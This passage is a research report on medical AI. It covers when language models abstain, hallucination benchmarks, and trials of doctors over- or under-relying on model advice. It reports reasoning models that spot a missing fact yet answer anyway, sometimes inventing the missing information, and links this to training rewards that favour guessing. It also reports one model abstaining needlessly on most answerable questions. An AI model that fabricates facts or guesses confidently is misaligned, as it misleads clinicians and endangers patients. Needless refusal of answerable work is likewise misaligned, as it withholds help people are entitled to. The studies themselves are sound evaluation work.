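Machcha and colleagues found that, in most models, offering an option to abstain increased uncertainty and abstention far more than removing a key fact did. They measured uncertainty by the number of options in the conformal set. Qwen2.5-14B fits this pattern, but GPT-4.1's sets grew more when the fact was missing.

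The overall finding is weaker than it sounds, because an extra option can make a set larger just by being included in it. In one setting, GPT-4o mini's average set grew from 5.71 options to 6.71, apparently because the set included every option both times. The comparison of abstention rates is also uneven, since a model can't choose to abstain when the question doesn't offer that choice.

When models had the option to abstain, removing the key fact from the questions raised Qwen2.5-14B's abstention rate by only seven percentage points, although its accuracy fell by more than ten. GPT-4.1 never abstained, even though it got about 40% of the incomplete questions wrong.

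Some of the incomplete questions were still answerable, so the researchers had people review a sample of 49. The reviewers judged that a clinician would have deferred, asked for more information or ordered tests in 38 of them. The Qwen models abstained in five of these 38 cases and in two of the other 11. They rarely abstained without cause, mainly because they abstained in only seven of the 49 cases.

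None of the four OpenAI models abstained on any of the AMBOSS questions. The instructions may explain part of this, because they told the models that one option was correct and asked them to make their "best effort" to select it, which discourages abstaining. A hospital could instead instruct a model in a way that encourages abstaining.

Larger models were no better at abstaining, and worked examples made almost no difference. Asking for step-by-step reasoning also had little effect, but this result is hard to rely on because the prompt asked models to explain their reasoning and also told them to output only the chosen option, so they may not have written any reasoning. GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy on the original questions fell from 45% to 21% with this prompt, which suggests that something went wrong. In a separate comparison, Qwen models abstained slightly less often with their built-in thinking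 mode on.

Qwen2.5-7B had the opposite problem. With the reasoning prompt, it abstained on 56% of the complete AMBOSS questions, so its coverage fell from 100% to 44%. Its selective risk, the share of answered questions it got wrong, fell only from 54% to 43%, and its share of correct answers across all the questions fell from 46% to 25%. Removing the key fact raised its abstention rate by only nine points, so most of its abstentions had little to do with whether the question was answerable.

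### Why reasoning models answer anyway

Kirichenko and colleagues found that models that reason at length often detect that a fact is missing, then answer as if they hadn't. Their benchmark, AbstentionBench, contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets, most of them outside medicine. The main measure is recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Saying "I don't know", asking for clarification and pointing out a false premise all count as abstaining.

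To isolate the effect of reasoning, the researchers compared two models before and after extra training in reasoning. After the training, the models abstained 24% less on average. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, where such training improves accuracy most. In some cases the model made up the missing information and then used it to solve the problem.

Giving s1.1, one of the reasoning models, more room to think improved its accuracy, but its recall stayed the same or fell. Doubt appeared more often in the reasoning traces than in the final answers, as did mentions of planted hints, so a doctor who sees only the final answer can miss the doubt.

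Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that training rewards are to blame. They examined an open model, Tülu 3, at successive stages of training. The early stages improved abstention on most types of question but reduced it on questions with missing context. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a computer could check, reduced abstention overall. The threshold rule predicts this, because if training gives 1 point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, the best strategy is always to guess.

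The medical results were among the worst in AbstentionBench. Recall was close to zero on MediQ, one of its 20 datasets, which tests medical reasoning with patient details held back. MediQ's original design lets a model question a simulated patient before answering, which is closer to clinical practice than adding "abstain" to a list of options. AbstentionBench doesn't test what a model would do with the patient's reply. A model could ask a sensible first question and still stop too early, or ask so many questions that the patient gives up.

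These results come from models that were current in 2024 and early 2025. A small language model judged which responses counted as abstentions, and in a check it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The 12% disagreement matters little for a recall close to zero, but it makes small differences between models uncertain.

Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a standing instruction that described when the model should not answer. The instruction increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without causing many more needless abstentions. They doubt that it fixes the underlying problem, but a developer of a medical product could add one today with almost no effort.

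### How often systems decline

In February 2025, researchers put 250 health questions to five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Meta AI). According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the chatbots refused only two. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments, and these topics suggest that the refusals reflected a policy more than uncertainty about the answers. The chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats, but the researchers rated half of the answers problematic and 20% highly problematic.

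Nicholas Tiller, who ran the audit, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he had expected some imperfections but not this level of failure. The *BMJ Open* study probably overstates how often ordinary questions get bad answers, because the researchers designed their prompts to push the chatbots towards misinformation. Many of the prompts therefore gave a chatbot good cause to challenge the question, but correcting a false premise doesn't count as a refusal, so the count of two refusals isn't a full measure of abstention.

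Newer models vary much more. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark of factual questions in six subject areas, including health. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports that when the benchmark was introduced in November 2025, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

The benchmark's hallucination rate shows how often a model guesses wrongly when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. In autumn 2026 it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but only 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Google offered Argon only to selected users at its launch in September, according to Artificial Analysis'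 *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

The rate can fall quickly from one model to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 51% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the benchmark in October, so the later 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't show that OpenAI's models have started guessing more.

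A model can have a low hallucination rate without answering many questions correctly. A model that refused every question would score 0%, and one of the lowest rates, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. A model can also have a high rate even though it answers most questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, answers 79% of the questions correctly and has the best net score, 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model gets about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate would then be about 57%, since that 12% is part of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly.

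Another model might answer 40% of the questions correctly and a fifth of the rest wrongly, a hallucination rate of only 20%. It would also get 12% of all questions wrong, but it would leave nearly half without a full answer. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error would do and whether the user has anyone else to ask.

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one and has no penalty for refusing. This sets c to 1, so a model scores best by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure, which would be reckless for a drug dose. The benchmark also tests what models remember, whereas clinical products usually search for sources first, so its rates don't transfer directly to medical use.

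### Confident errors and needless caution

The signals of doubt all measure how strongly a model favours its answer, so they miss errors that the model makes consistently. A model that has learned nitrofurantoin as the usual answer may recommend it ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy is then zero, whether the patient is 20 weeks pregnant or 39 weeks pregnant, when the drug is usually avoided.

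A false document can have the same effect, because it may bias every repeated answer in the same direction. Reasoning traces can also make token probabilities misleading. Once a trace has settled on a drug, the model usually gives that drug's name a high probability in the final answer, even if the earlier steps were weak.

Omissions are even harder to catch from a model's confidence. A model can be highly and correctly confident that NICE lists nitrofurantoin as a first choice in pregnancy, but that confidence doesn't show that it left out the warning. Most of the severe errors in the NOHARM study were omissions.

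A test of OpenEvidence shows how a medical AI tool can fail to abstain in the dangerous cases. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) had the tool decide how urgently patients needed care. They used an existing benchmark of 30 clinical scenarios, each written with and without objective clinical data. Varying the patients' details and circumstances brought the total to 960 prompts.

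OpenEvidence declined to assign a level of urgency in 65 of the 960 cases, or 6.8%. All 65 described only symptoms, and the patients needed either home care or a routine appointment. It never declined to rate an emergency, but it rated 12.5% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, rising to 25% when the prompt gave only symptoms.

The tool never declined an emergency, which isn't a fault in itself. If a patient may be having a heart attack, the right response is to send them to hospital without waiting for more information. But the tool assigned too low a level to a quarter of the symptom-only emergencies, when it could have said that it needed more data. The patients it did decline to assess were in little danger from a wrong answer.

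OpenEvidence also recommended more urgent care than necessary for 68% of the patients who could have stayed at home. A system can therefore have a low refusal rate and still send many people to clinics and emergency departments unnecessarily. In the clear-cut half of the prompts, OpenEvidence gave a recommendation in 449 of 480 cases (a coverage of about 94%) and was right in 71.3% of those (a selective risk of about 29%). The errors include both recommendations that were too urgent and ones that were not urgent enough.

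ChatGPT Health, a product for the public, had done much worse on emergencies in an earlier test with the same cases, underestimating the urgency of 51.6% of them. The gap may partly reflect changes in the underlying models between the tests.

OpenEvidence did much better when the prompt included objective clinical data. It underestimated none of the emergencies, and it recommended unnecessarily urgent care for home-care patients 57.8% of the time, down from 78.7%. This suggests that the product could require certain facts before it answers certain questions, a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. For example, it could refuse to name an antibiotic for a pregnant patient until the clinician enters the week of pregnancy.

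## Do clinicians catch the model's mistakes?

Clinicians miss many of the model's mistakes, and they also leave much of its good advice unused. In one simulation, at least 13 of 20 doctors overlooked each of four errors in AI-written messages to patients. In a larger trial, doctors with access to a strong model wrote better treatment plans than doctors without one, but they left out useful suggestions and still scored below many models working alone. Being more suspicious of the model could help doctors catch its mistakes, but it could also lead them to ignore more of its good advice.

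### How researchers measure reliance

To measure reliance, researchers give doctors advice that is sometimes wrong. They usually plant the errors themselves, so they know which recommendations the doctors should reject. They then calculate the share of wrong recommendations that the doctors accept (over-reliance) and the share of right ones that the doctors reject (under-reliance).

An experiment needs to include both good and bad advice. Nitrofurantoin is a good recommendation at 20 weeks of pregnancy but a bad one at 39. If researchers tested only the 39-week case, a doctor who refuses to give the drug to any pregnant patient would get a perfect score. They would need the 20-week case to see that this doctor isn't weighing the advice.

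Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice. Suppose two doctors each receive advice on 100 cases, and the advice is right in 80 of them. Doctor A accepts everything and gets 80 cases right. Doctor B rejects the wrong advice in all 20 cases and finds the right answer each time, but also rejects the right advice in 20 others, and so gets 80 right too.

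| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Right advice rejected (under-reliance) | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% |

A warning that the model makes mistakes might help Doctor A. It could only make Doctor B worse.

A doctor can also agree with wrong advice without relying on it, if the doctor would have made the same mistake alone. Researchers therefore need to know what doctors decide without the advice. They can ask each doctor for a decision before and after showing the advice, and count how often doctors change their minds. But a doctor who has committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. Researchers can instead randomly assign some doctors to work without the advice, which avoids that problem but shows only the average effect on a group.

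Most real tasks don't end in a yes or no, so the main trials have doctors write a diagnosis or a plan, which graders then score. But as with overall accuracy, a low score doesn't show whether the doctor accepted bad advice or ignored good advice.

### Errors planted in diagnostic advice

Qazi and colleagues ran a trial of over-reliance on a language model in Pakistan between June and August 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). They recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

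Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary reference sources. Half of the doctors received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that the cases were fictitious, the errors were clinically significant, and about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

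Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which group had written them. They looked at the diagnoses each participant considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−8.3 to −19.7) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−10.0 to −26.6) |

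The differences in the last column are statistically adjusted, so they don't match the simple gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points. The second row includes partial credit, so it isn't quite the share of correct diagnoses. The trial's registration, as copied by MedPath, lists 18 points for the most accurate diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and none for a wrong one.

Both groups received sound advice on three of the cases, which dilutes the measured effect of the bad advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the adjusted gap in reasoning scores would average about 28 points on the other three. Scores also varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, compared with 19.7), which suggests the bad advice lowered some scores a lot and others hardly at all.

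Some of the gap may not be over-reliance, though. One group had correct advice on six cases and the other on three. A doctor who spotted a planted error and ignored it still had to solve the case without help, and would probably have scored lower than a doctor with correct advice. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't separate the harm done by wrong advice from the loss of correct advice. The trial's registration (Veeva's copy, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*) nevertheless treats a larger gap as a sign of stronger automation bias.

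Over-reliance probably caused some of the loss, because doctors given similarly flawed advice in a later trial did better when they also saw warning cues (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

The sample was small, and all 44 doctors were volunteers registered in Pakistan. Doctors elsewhere may have more or less experience with these tools. All the participants had taken the AI course, so the trial doesn't show whether training reduces over-reliance. It suggests that considerable over-reliance can remain after 20 hours of training, including some on critical evaluation.

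The planted errors make it hard to apply the result to practice. Doctors in the second group received bad advice on half of their cases, which is probably far more than a current model would give on similar cases. The average loss in a real clinic should therefore be smaller. But the chance that a doctor accepts any one error could be higher there, since doctors have little reason to check a tool that has been right a hundred times in a row. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than those models make on their own. A doctor with a real patient can also repeat the examination or wait for a test result, either of which might expose a wrong diagnosis.

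### Errors in messages to patients

A doctor who consults a chatbot about a diagnosis still has to write the answer. But when a system drafts a reply to a patient, any error in the draft reaches the patient unless the doctor removes it.

Researchers at MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory tested this with 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area. The doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-written replies to common questions from patients. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, four of the drafts contained significant errors:

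- The name of a medicine had a typing error.
- The advice on COVID-19 vaccination was out of date.
- The reply failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- The reply treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors. Only one doctor caught all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one message containing an error. Only five flagged the child with ketoacidosis, although the symptoms were typical.

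Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth of the doctors must have edited the draft and left the error in. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* notes that research on these tools often uses the amount of editing as a measure. This is a problem because a doctor can rewrite a greeting or soften the tone of a message without checking the medical content.

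In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Their trust had some basis, because 14 of the 18 drafts contained no significant error. The researchers suspect that this reliability was partly why the doctors missed errors, since people tend to become less watchful as a system becomes more reliable.

A simulation with twenty doctors can't provide a reliable error rate for clinics. The miss rates also don't show how many of these doctors would have overlooked the ketoacidosis if they had answered the message from scratch. A busy doctor might have mistaken it for a stomach bug even without using a model.

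This risk may also be lower in real clinics, because many doctors don't use the drafts. The scoping review found that adoption was low in live pilots and that the drafts almost always needed editing before a doctor could send them. Ignoring the drafts can be sensible, because their errors and unnecessary detail could leave doctors with more editing to do, according to a study described in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

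### Good advice left unused

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), an early trial, raised the opposite worry. In late 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 50 US doctors to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as UpToDate and Google, and had an hour for up to six cases. The cases were based on real patients but had never been made public, so the model could not have learned the answers in training.

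The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a margin of error from −4 to 8. A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that this range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, so the trial doesn't show that GPT-4 made no difference. Doctors who used ChatGPT more than once a month seemed to gain slightly more, at 5 points, but the margin of error for that group was −7 to 16.

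The researchers also gave the same cases to GPT-4 alone, and its median score over three runs was 92%. GPT-4 scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 30 points.

The trial didn't test whether the doctors saw excellent advice and rejected it. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while the doctors could type whatever they liked, so many of them may never have received answers as good as those that scored 92%. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists other possible explanations, including that doctors stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. All of these explanations remain guesses. A hospital could fix poor prompts by providing better ones, but that would do little good if doctors were dismissing correct advice.

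Doctors gained more from GPT-4 when the task was to decide what to do next. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* randomly assigned 92 doctors to work through five cases with or without it. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (margin of error 2.7 to 10.2) and added about two minutes per case, according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. The gain may have been larger because a management plan has many parts, so a model can add a missing test or follow-up visit without challenging the doctor's opinion. But the two trials also used different cases and scoring, and the review notes that either could explain the difference.

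The NOHARM study, which rated models' advice on specialist consultations, also tested doctors, and it has the most useful evidence on unused advice. Its trial included 101 US physicians who worked in internal, family, emergency or general medicine. Each wrote plans for six cases, with two cases under each of three conditions:

1. Conventional resources only, such as web searches and reference works, without AI tools.
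2. A chat window with GPT-5.4, but no other AI tools.
3. Any resource they liked, including chatbots and clinical products such as OpenEvidence.

In this crossover design, every doctor worked under every condition, so a few unusually good doctors couldn't skew the result towards one condition. The study produced 606 plans, 202 for each condition. The same AI grader that had scored the models then scored the doctors' plans, using the same physician ratings. The score combined how many of the needed actions a plan included with how many of its actions were appropriate, and gave extra weight to actions that could do the most harm.

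Doctors scored higher under both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. Some didn't use the AI when they could, and the difference in scores was larger between those who used it and those who didn't. This second comparison is weaker evidence because the doctors chose whether to use AI. Better doctors might have been more likely to use it, or doctors might have chosen it for particular kinds of cases.

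Even with help, the doctors scored below many of the leading models working alone. When they chatted with the model, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and in at least half of those cases they sent only one. Sending more messages was not associated with better scores.

The researchers then compared GPT-5.4's suggestions with what the doctor wrote in about 230 encounters, looking for highly beneficial actions that only one of them had included. Doctors left out many appropriate recommendations from the chat, but they also supplied some that the model had missed. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 did in those chats.

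This is better evidence of under-use than the gap in the trial by Goh and colleagues, because we know the good advice was on the doctor's screen. But a doctor who omits a recommendation hasn't always rejected it. The doctor may consider counselling or follow-up too obvious to write down, or somebody else's job, and the grader was strict about actions that a plan only implied. The instructions asked for complete plans, but doctors have less reason to be thorough when writing for a study than for a patient.

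The trial also provides little evidence about over-reliance, because GPT-5.4's advice contained no planted errors. The finding that doctors should have adopted all of its suggestions applies to a strong model on these 100 cases, and adopting every suggestion would be dangerous in the cases in Pakistan.

### Too much trust or too little use

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from their design. A trial with planted errors can reveal over-reliance, but it reveals under-reliance only if researchers also count the good advice doctors reject. When researchers give doctors a strong model and score the results, they tend to find unused advice, because the model gives much more good advice than bad. The same doctors could be accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice.

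How doctors receive the advice probably matters too. A drafted message goes to the patient unless the doctor changes it, so a hurried or tired doctor lets errors through. In the NOHARM trial, the model's suggestions entered the plan only if the doctor added them, so a hurried doctor left good advice out. None of these studies compared the two arrangements directly. This also can't be the whole explanation, because the doctors in the Pakistan study wrote their own answers and consulted ChatGPT only if they wished, and the flawed advice still seems to have misled some of them.

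The relative skill of the doctor and the model may matter more. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments found that human-AI collaboration improved results when the people were better at the task than the model, and worsened them when the model was better. Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors rely on this finding in an August 2026 *JAMA* article, summarised in epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026). They argue that AI alone will probably outperform doctors, with or without AI, at five mental tasks in medicine, including diagnosis and choosing tests.

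In the NOHARM trial, doctors with AI did worse than the model alone but better than doctors without it. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a model should compare doctors who use it with doctors who don't. Comparing doctors who use the model with the model alone shows instead whether a doctor's check improves the model's answers.

Some arithmetic shows why a check can make good answers worse. A reviewer corrects some of the model's wrong answers and overrules some of its right ones. Let *a* be the share of cases the model gets right, *o* the reviewer's over-reliance and *u* the reviewer's under-reliance. Let *r* be the chance that a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one. If every case has a single right answer, review beats the model alone only when:

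(1 − a)(1 − o)r > a × u

The left side is the share of cases in which the reviewer fixes an error, and the right side is the share in which the reviewer introduces one. The table applies this to a hypothetical reviewer who rejects half of the model's wrong answers, corrects 80% of the ones rejected, and overrules 4% of the model's right answers.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Weaker model | Stronger model |
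|---|---|---|
| Right before review | 700 | 950 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 120 | 20 |
| Right answers overruled | 28 | 38 |
| Right after review | 792 | 932 |

The reviewer is equally careful in both columns, but adds 92 right answers to the weaker model's total and subtracts 18 from the stronger model's. Even a reviewer who rejected every wrong answer would raise the stronger model's total by only two. If people also become less watchful as a model improves, as the message study's researchers suggest, review of a strong model would catch even fewer errors than the table shows.

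The table counts all errors equally, although some do more harm than others, so it doesn't show that strong models work better without review. A reviewer who stops 20 dangerous prescriptions and needlessly changes 38 harmless ones has probably helped patients.

The trials also gave the doctor and the model the same facts, which removes much of what makes a reviewer useful. Clinicians had selected and summarised the cases that Goh and colleagues used, and the NOHARM team added missing details to its cases. In a clinic, a doctor can catch an error by knowing things about the patient that the model doesn't, even if the model knows more medicine.

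The argument by Emanuel and his co-authors has other weaknesses. Nearly all of their evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and they set aside a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is reasonable, but they also cite GPT-4's score of 92%, which is just as old. Two of the four have commercial interests in autonomous care, one as chief executive of an AI clinic company and the other as an investor in it. They make an exception for radiology, where they think doctors and AI still work best together because AI alone hasn't reliably outperformed doctors. The inequality implies the same for any task where the model is often wrong and the reviewer can tell when it is.

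Expertise seems to affect which mistake a reviewer makes. Epocrates reports that algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice even when it is good, appears in 75% of studies of such advice and is strongest among experts. A cardiologist may therefore be more likely to overrule correct advice about the heart. A doctor in an unfamiliar field has less knowledge to check the advice against and is probably more likely to accept a wrong answer. The OpenEvidence usage figures show that doctors are often in this position. If regular use of AI erodes their skills, it may put more of them there.

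So over-reliance is likely to be the bigger problem when the model is weak at the task, when its text goes out by default, or when the reviewer doesn't know the field. Under-use is likely to be the bigger problem when a strong model advises an expert who has already formed an opinion. This makes it risky to tell all doctors to be more sceptical. Suppose such a warning cuts the over-reliance of the reviewer in the table from 50% to 25%. With the stronger model, the reviewer then corrects ten more wrong answers per 1,000 cases. But if the warning also makes the reviewer overrule 6% of right answers instead of 4%, it adds 19 errors.

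## What makes clinicians better at checking AI answers?

Warnings about individual cases have the best evidence so far. In a trial with planted errors, doctors who saw these warnings scored about eight points higher than doctors who didn't. Doctors also did better with a system that showed their own diagnoses beside the model's. Citations and explanations are less dependable, because both can make a wrong answer more convincing. In one study, doctors who thought a citation supported the model's wrong answer abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

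The studies measured different things, and a tool that clinicians like won't necessarily help them find errors.

| Change to the review | Who took part | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| Warning cues | 72 physicians | Diagnostic reasoning score, with planted errors |
| Model's opinion before or after the doctor's own | 70 physicians | Diagnostic reasoning score and time per case |
| Citations that the doctor must judge | 46 physicians | Whether doctors accepted right advice and resisted wrong advice |
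| A link from each sentence to its source | 46 clinicians and medical students | Ease of use and opinions of the tool |
| Longer explanations | 101 radiologists | Correct diagnoses, and agreement with right and wrong advice |
| Advice withheld until a physician approves it | Physicians overseeing 60 simulated scenarios | Quality of the approved decisions and time spent |

### Warning cues

After their first trial of flawed ChatGPT advice, Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They had 72 doctors with AI training diagnose six written cases, and the doctors could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical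 tests and, for each case, a confidence rating with a red, orange or green light.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 produced the rating, so the model that supplied the advice was also one of its three raters. According to Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, each model rated its confidence in the recommendation, and the mean determined the colour. A mean below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy gave a red light, a mean of 100% gave green, and anything in between gave orange.

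Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be small or quite large. The score covers all of a doctor's written reasoning, including the evidence for each diagnosis and the proposed next steps, so it isn't a count of errors caught. Some of the gain may have come from the three sound recommendations, if an encouraging light led doctors to use advice they would otherwise have ignored. The trial can't separate the effects of the coloured light and the accuracy figure, because the same doctors saw both.

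A wrong rating could do harm by giving the doctor a reason to stop checking bad advice, if the light is green, or to reject good advice, if it is red. The trial's registration includes a plan to compare the cues' effect across colours, which would help show how often this happens, but the abstract gives only the overall result.

Averaging can also hide a low rating that would be a useful warning. Suppose ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy is 90%, and the three models rate a recommendation at 100%, 95% and 80%. The mean is about 92%, so the light is orange, even though one rating is much lower than the others.

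The planted errors may have made the raters' job easier, because other models could detect that the altered advice no longer fitted the case. Errors that models make on their own may be harder for similar models to detect. All three raters may also lack the same fact, such as the week of pregnancy.

The trial also had far more errors than a good model would make, which makes warnings look more reliable. Suppose a warning appears on 60% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, there are 300 correct warnings and 50 false alarms. If only 5% are wrong, there are 30 correct warnings and 95 false alarms. About three in four warnings are then false, and doctors who notice this may soon ignore them all.

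### Whose opinion comes first

A doctor who sees the model's diagnosis first may find it hard to think of another. A doctor who answers first avoids this, but has to do more work and may become attached to a mistake. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two arrangements in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), using a version of GPT-4 with special instructions.

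The trial included 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases. In one group, the model gave its diagnoses and next steps before the doctors answered. In the other, the doctors answered using conventional resources, pasted the case and their answer into the system, and then decided whether to revise their answer. The system could also show both sets of diagnoses side by side, with their agreements, disagreements and a short critique of each.

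Doctors scored 85% when the model went first and 82% when it went second. The second group had scored 75% with conventional resources, before seeing the model's answers. The 3-point difference between 85% and 82% was within the margin of error, and the trial was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when the model went first, with an uncertainty range of 1.1 to 16 points.

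Having the model go first also seemed to save a little time. Cases took an average of 631 seconds when the model went first and 688 seconds when it went second. This difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

These results don't show that it's safer for the model to go first, because the model alone averaged 87% on these cases, so doctors who followed it usually gained. The researchers planted no errors, and a less accurate model could reverse the result. Even with this model, scores for the diagnosis and next steps in the second-opinion group fell in 8% of cases after the doctor saw its answer, usually by one point out of four, though they rose in 36%.

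The doctor's answer could also influence the model. Everett and colleagues told the model to analyse each case independently, but in the second-opinion group it could see what the doctor had written. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of second-opinion cases, compared with 3% when the model went first. A model that repeats the doctor's diagnoses is a poor check on them, so the system could have the model answer before it receives the doctor's text, while still hiding the model's answer until the doctor has answered.

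In the earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which used the same cases and scoring, ordinary GPT-4 made little difference to doctors' scores. Everett and colleagues credit their system's design for the improvement. That is plausible, but experience with generative AI could also have contributed, since only 8% of their doctors had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. A direct test would randomly assign doctors to the ordinary chatbot or the specially designed one.

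Small changes to the task may also affect how closely clinicians read AI answers. Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI*, watched 12 clinicians work through complex cases. With an ordinary chat window, the clinicians tended to scan the answer for one detail that confirmed their view and then move on. Five of the 12 had a different task, writing a note to a specialist and then using it as the prompt. These five engaged more deeply with the model's reasoning, but the study didn't test whether their decisions improved.

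### Do clinicians open the sources?

There seem to be no published usage logs showing how often clinicians open the citations in AI answers, so the best available evidence is what doctors say they do. According to Gizmodo, NBC News asked doctors how often they click the source links in OpenEvidence, and most said they do so only when they get an unexpected result.

Checking only surprising answers is a sensible way to save time, but it misses errors that look normal. A recommendation of nitrofurantoin in pregnancy wouldn't surprise most doctors, so few would open the NICE entry and find the warning about use at term.

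Studies of people other than clinicians have recorded actual clicks. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional chatbot. In four of each person's tasks, the answer came with three links. In those tasks, 189 people never clicked a link, and 45 clicked at least one in each of the four.

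In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, but the students rarely opened the references. Click rates were below 25% for every chatbot and about 12% for ChatGPT, which had the most engagement. The students were still mostly satisfied with the answers.

Doctors may click on citations more often than these groups because they are responsible for the patient, or less often because they know more and have less time. OpenEvidence cites so many sources per answer that even a conscientious doctor would probably open only a few. A product's operator could measure how often doctors open citations from its own logs, ideally with separate figures for questions outside the doctor's specialty.

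### Do sources make people accept wrong answers?

Sources can help people reject wrong answers. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, the chatbot's answers were right half the time and came with an explanation, sources, both or neither. The table shows how often people submitted the same answer as the chatbot.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when the chatbot was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
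|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers were given alone, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources to these answers lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten points and raised agreement with right ones by six.

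When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source found the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The people who opened one may already have been more careful, so reading the sources may not explain the whole difference.

The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Medical citations are often less reliable, and doctors can misread a source that covers the right topic but doesn't support the answer. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval system the researchers had built, and judged whether each cited passage supported it. They could then change their own answer.

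CORA raised the doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their judgement of the citations was closely linked to whether they followed the advice.

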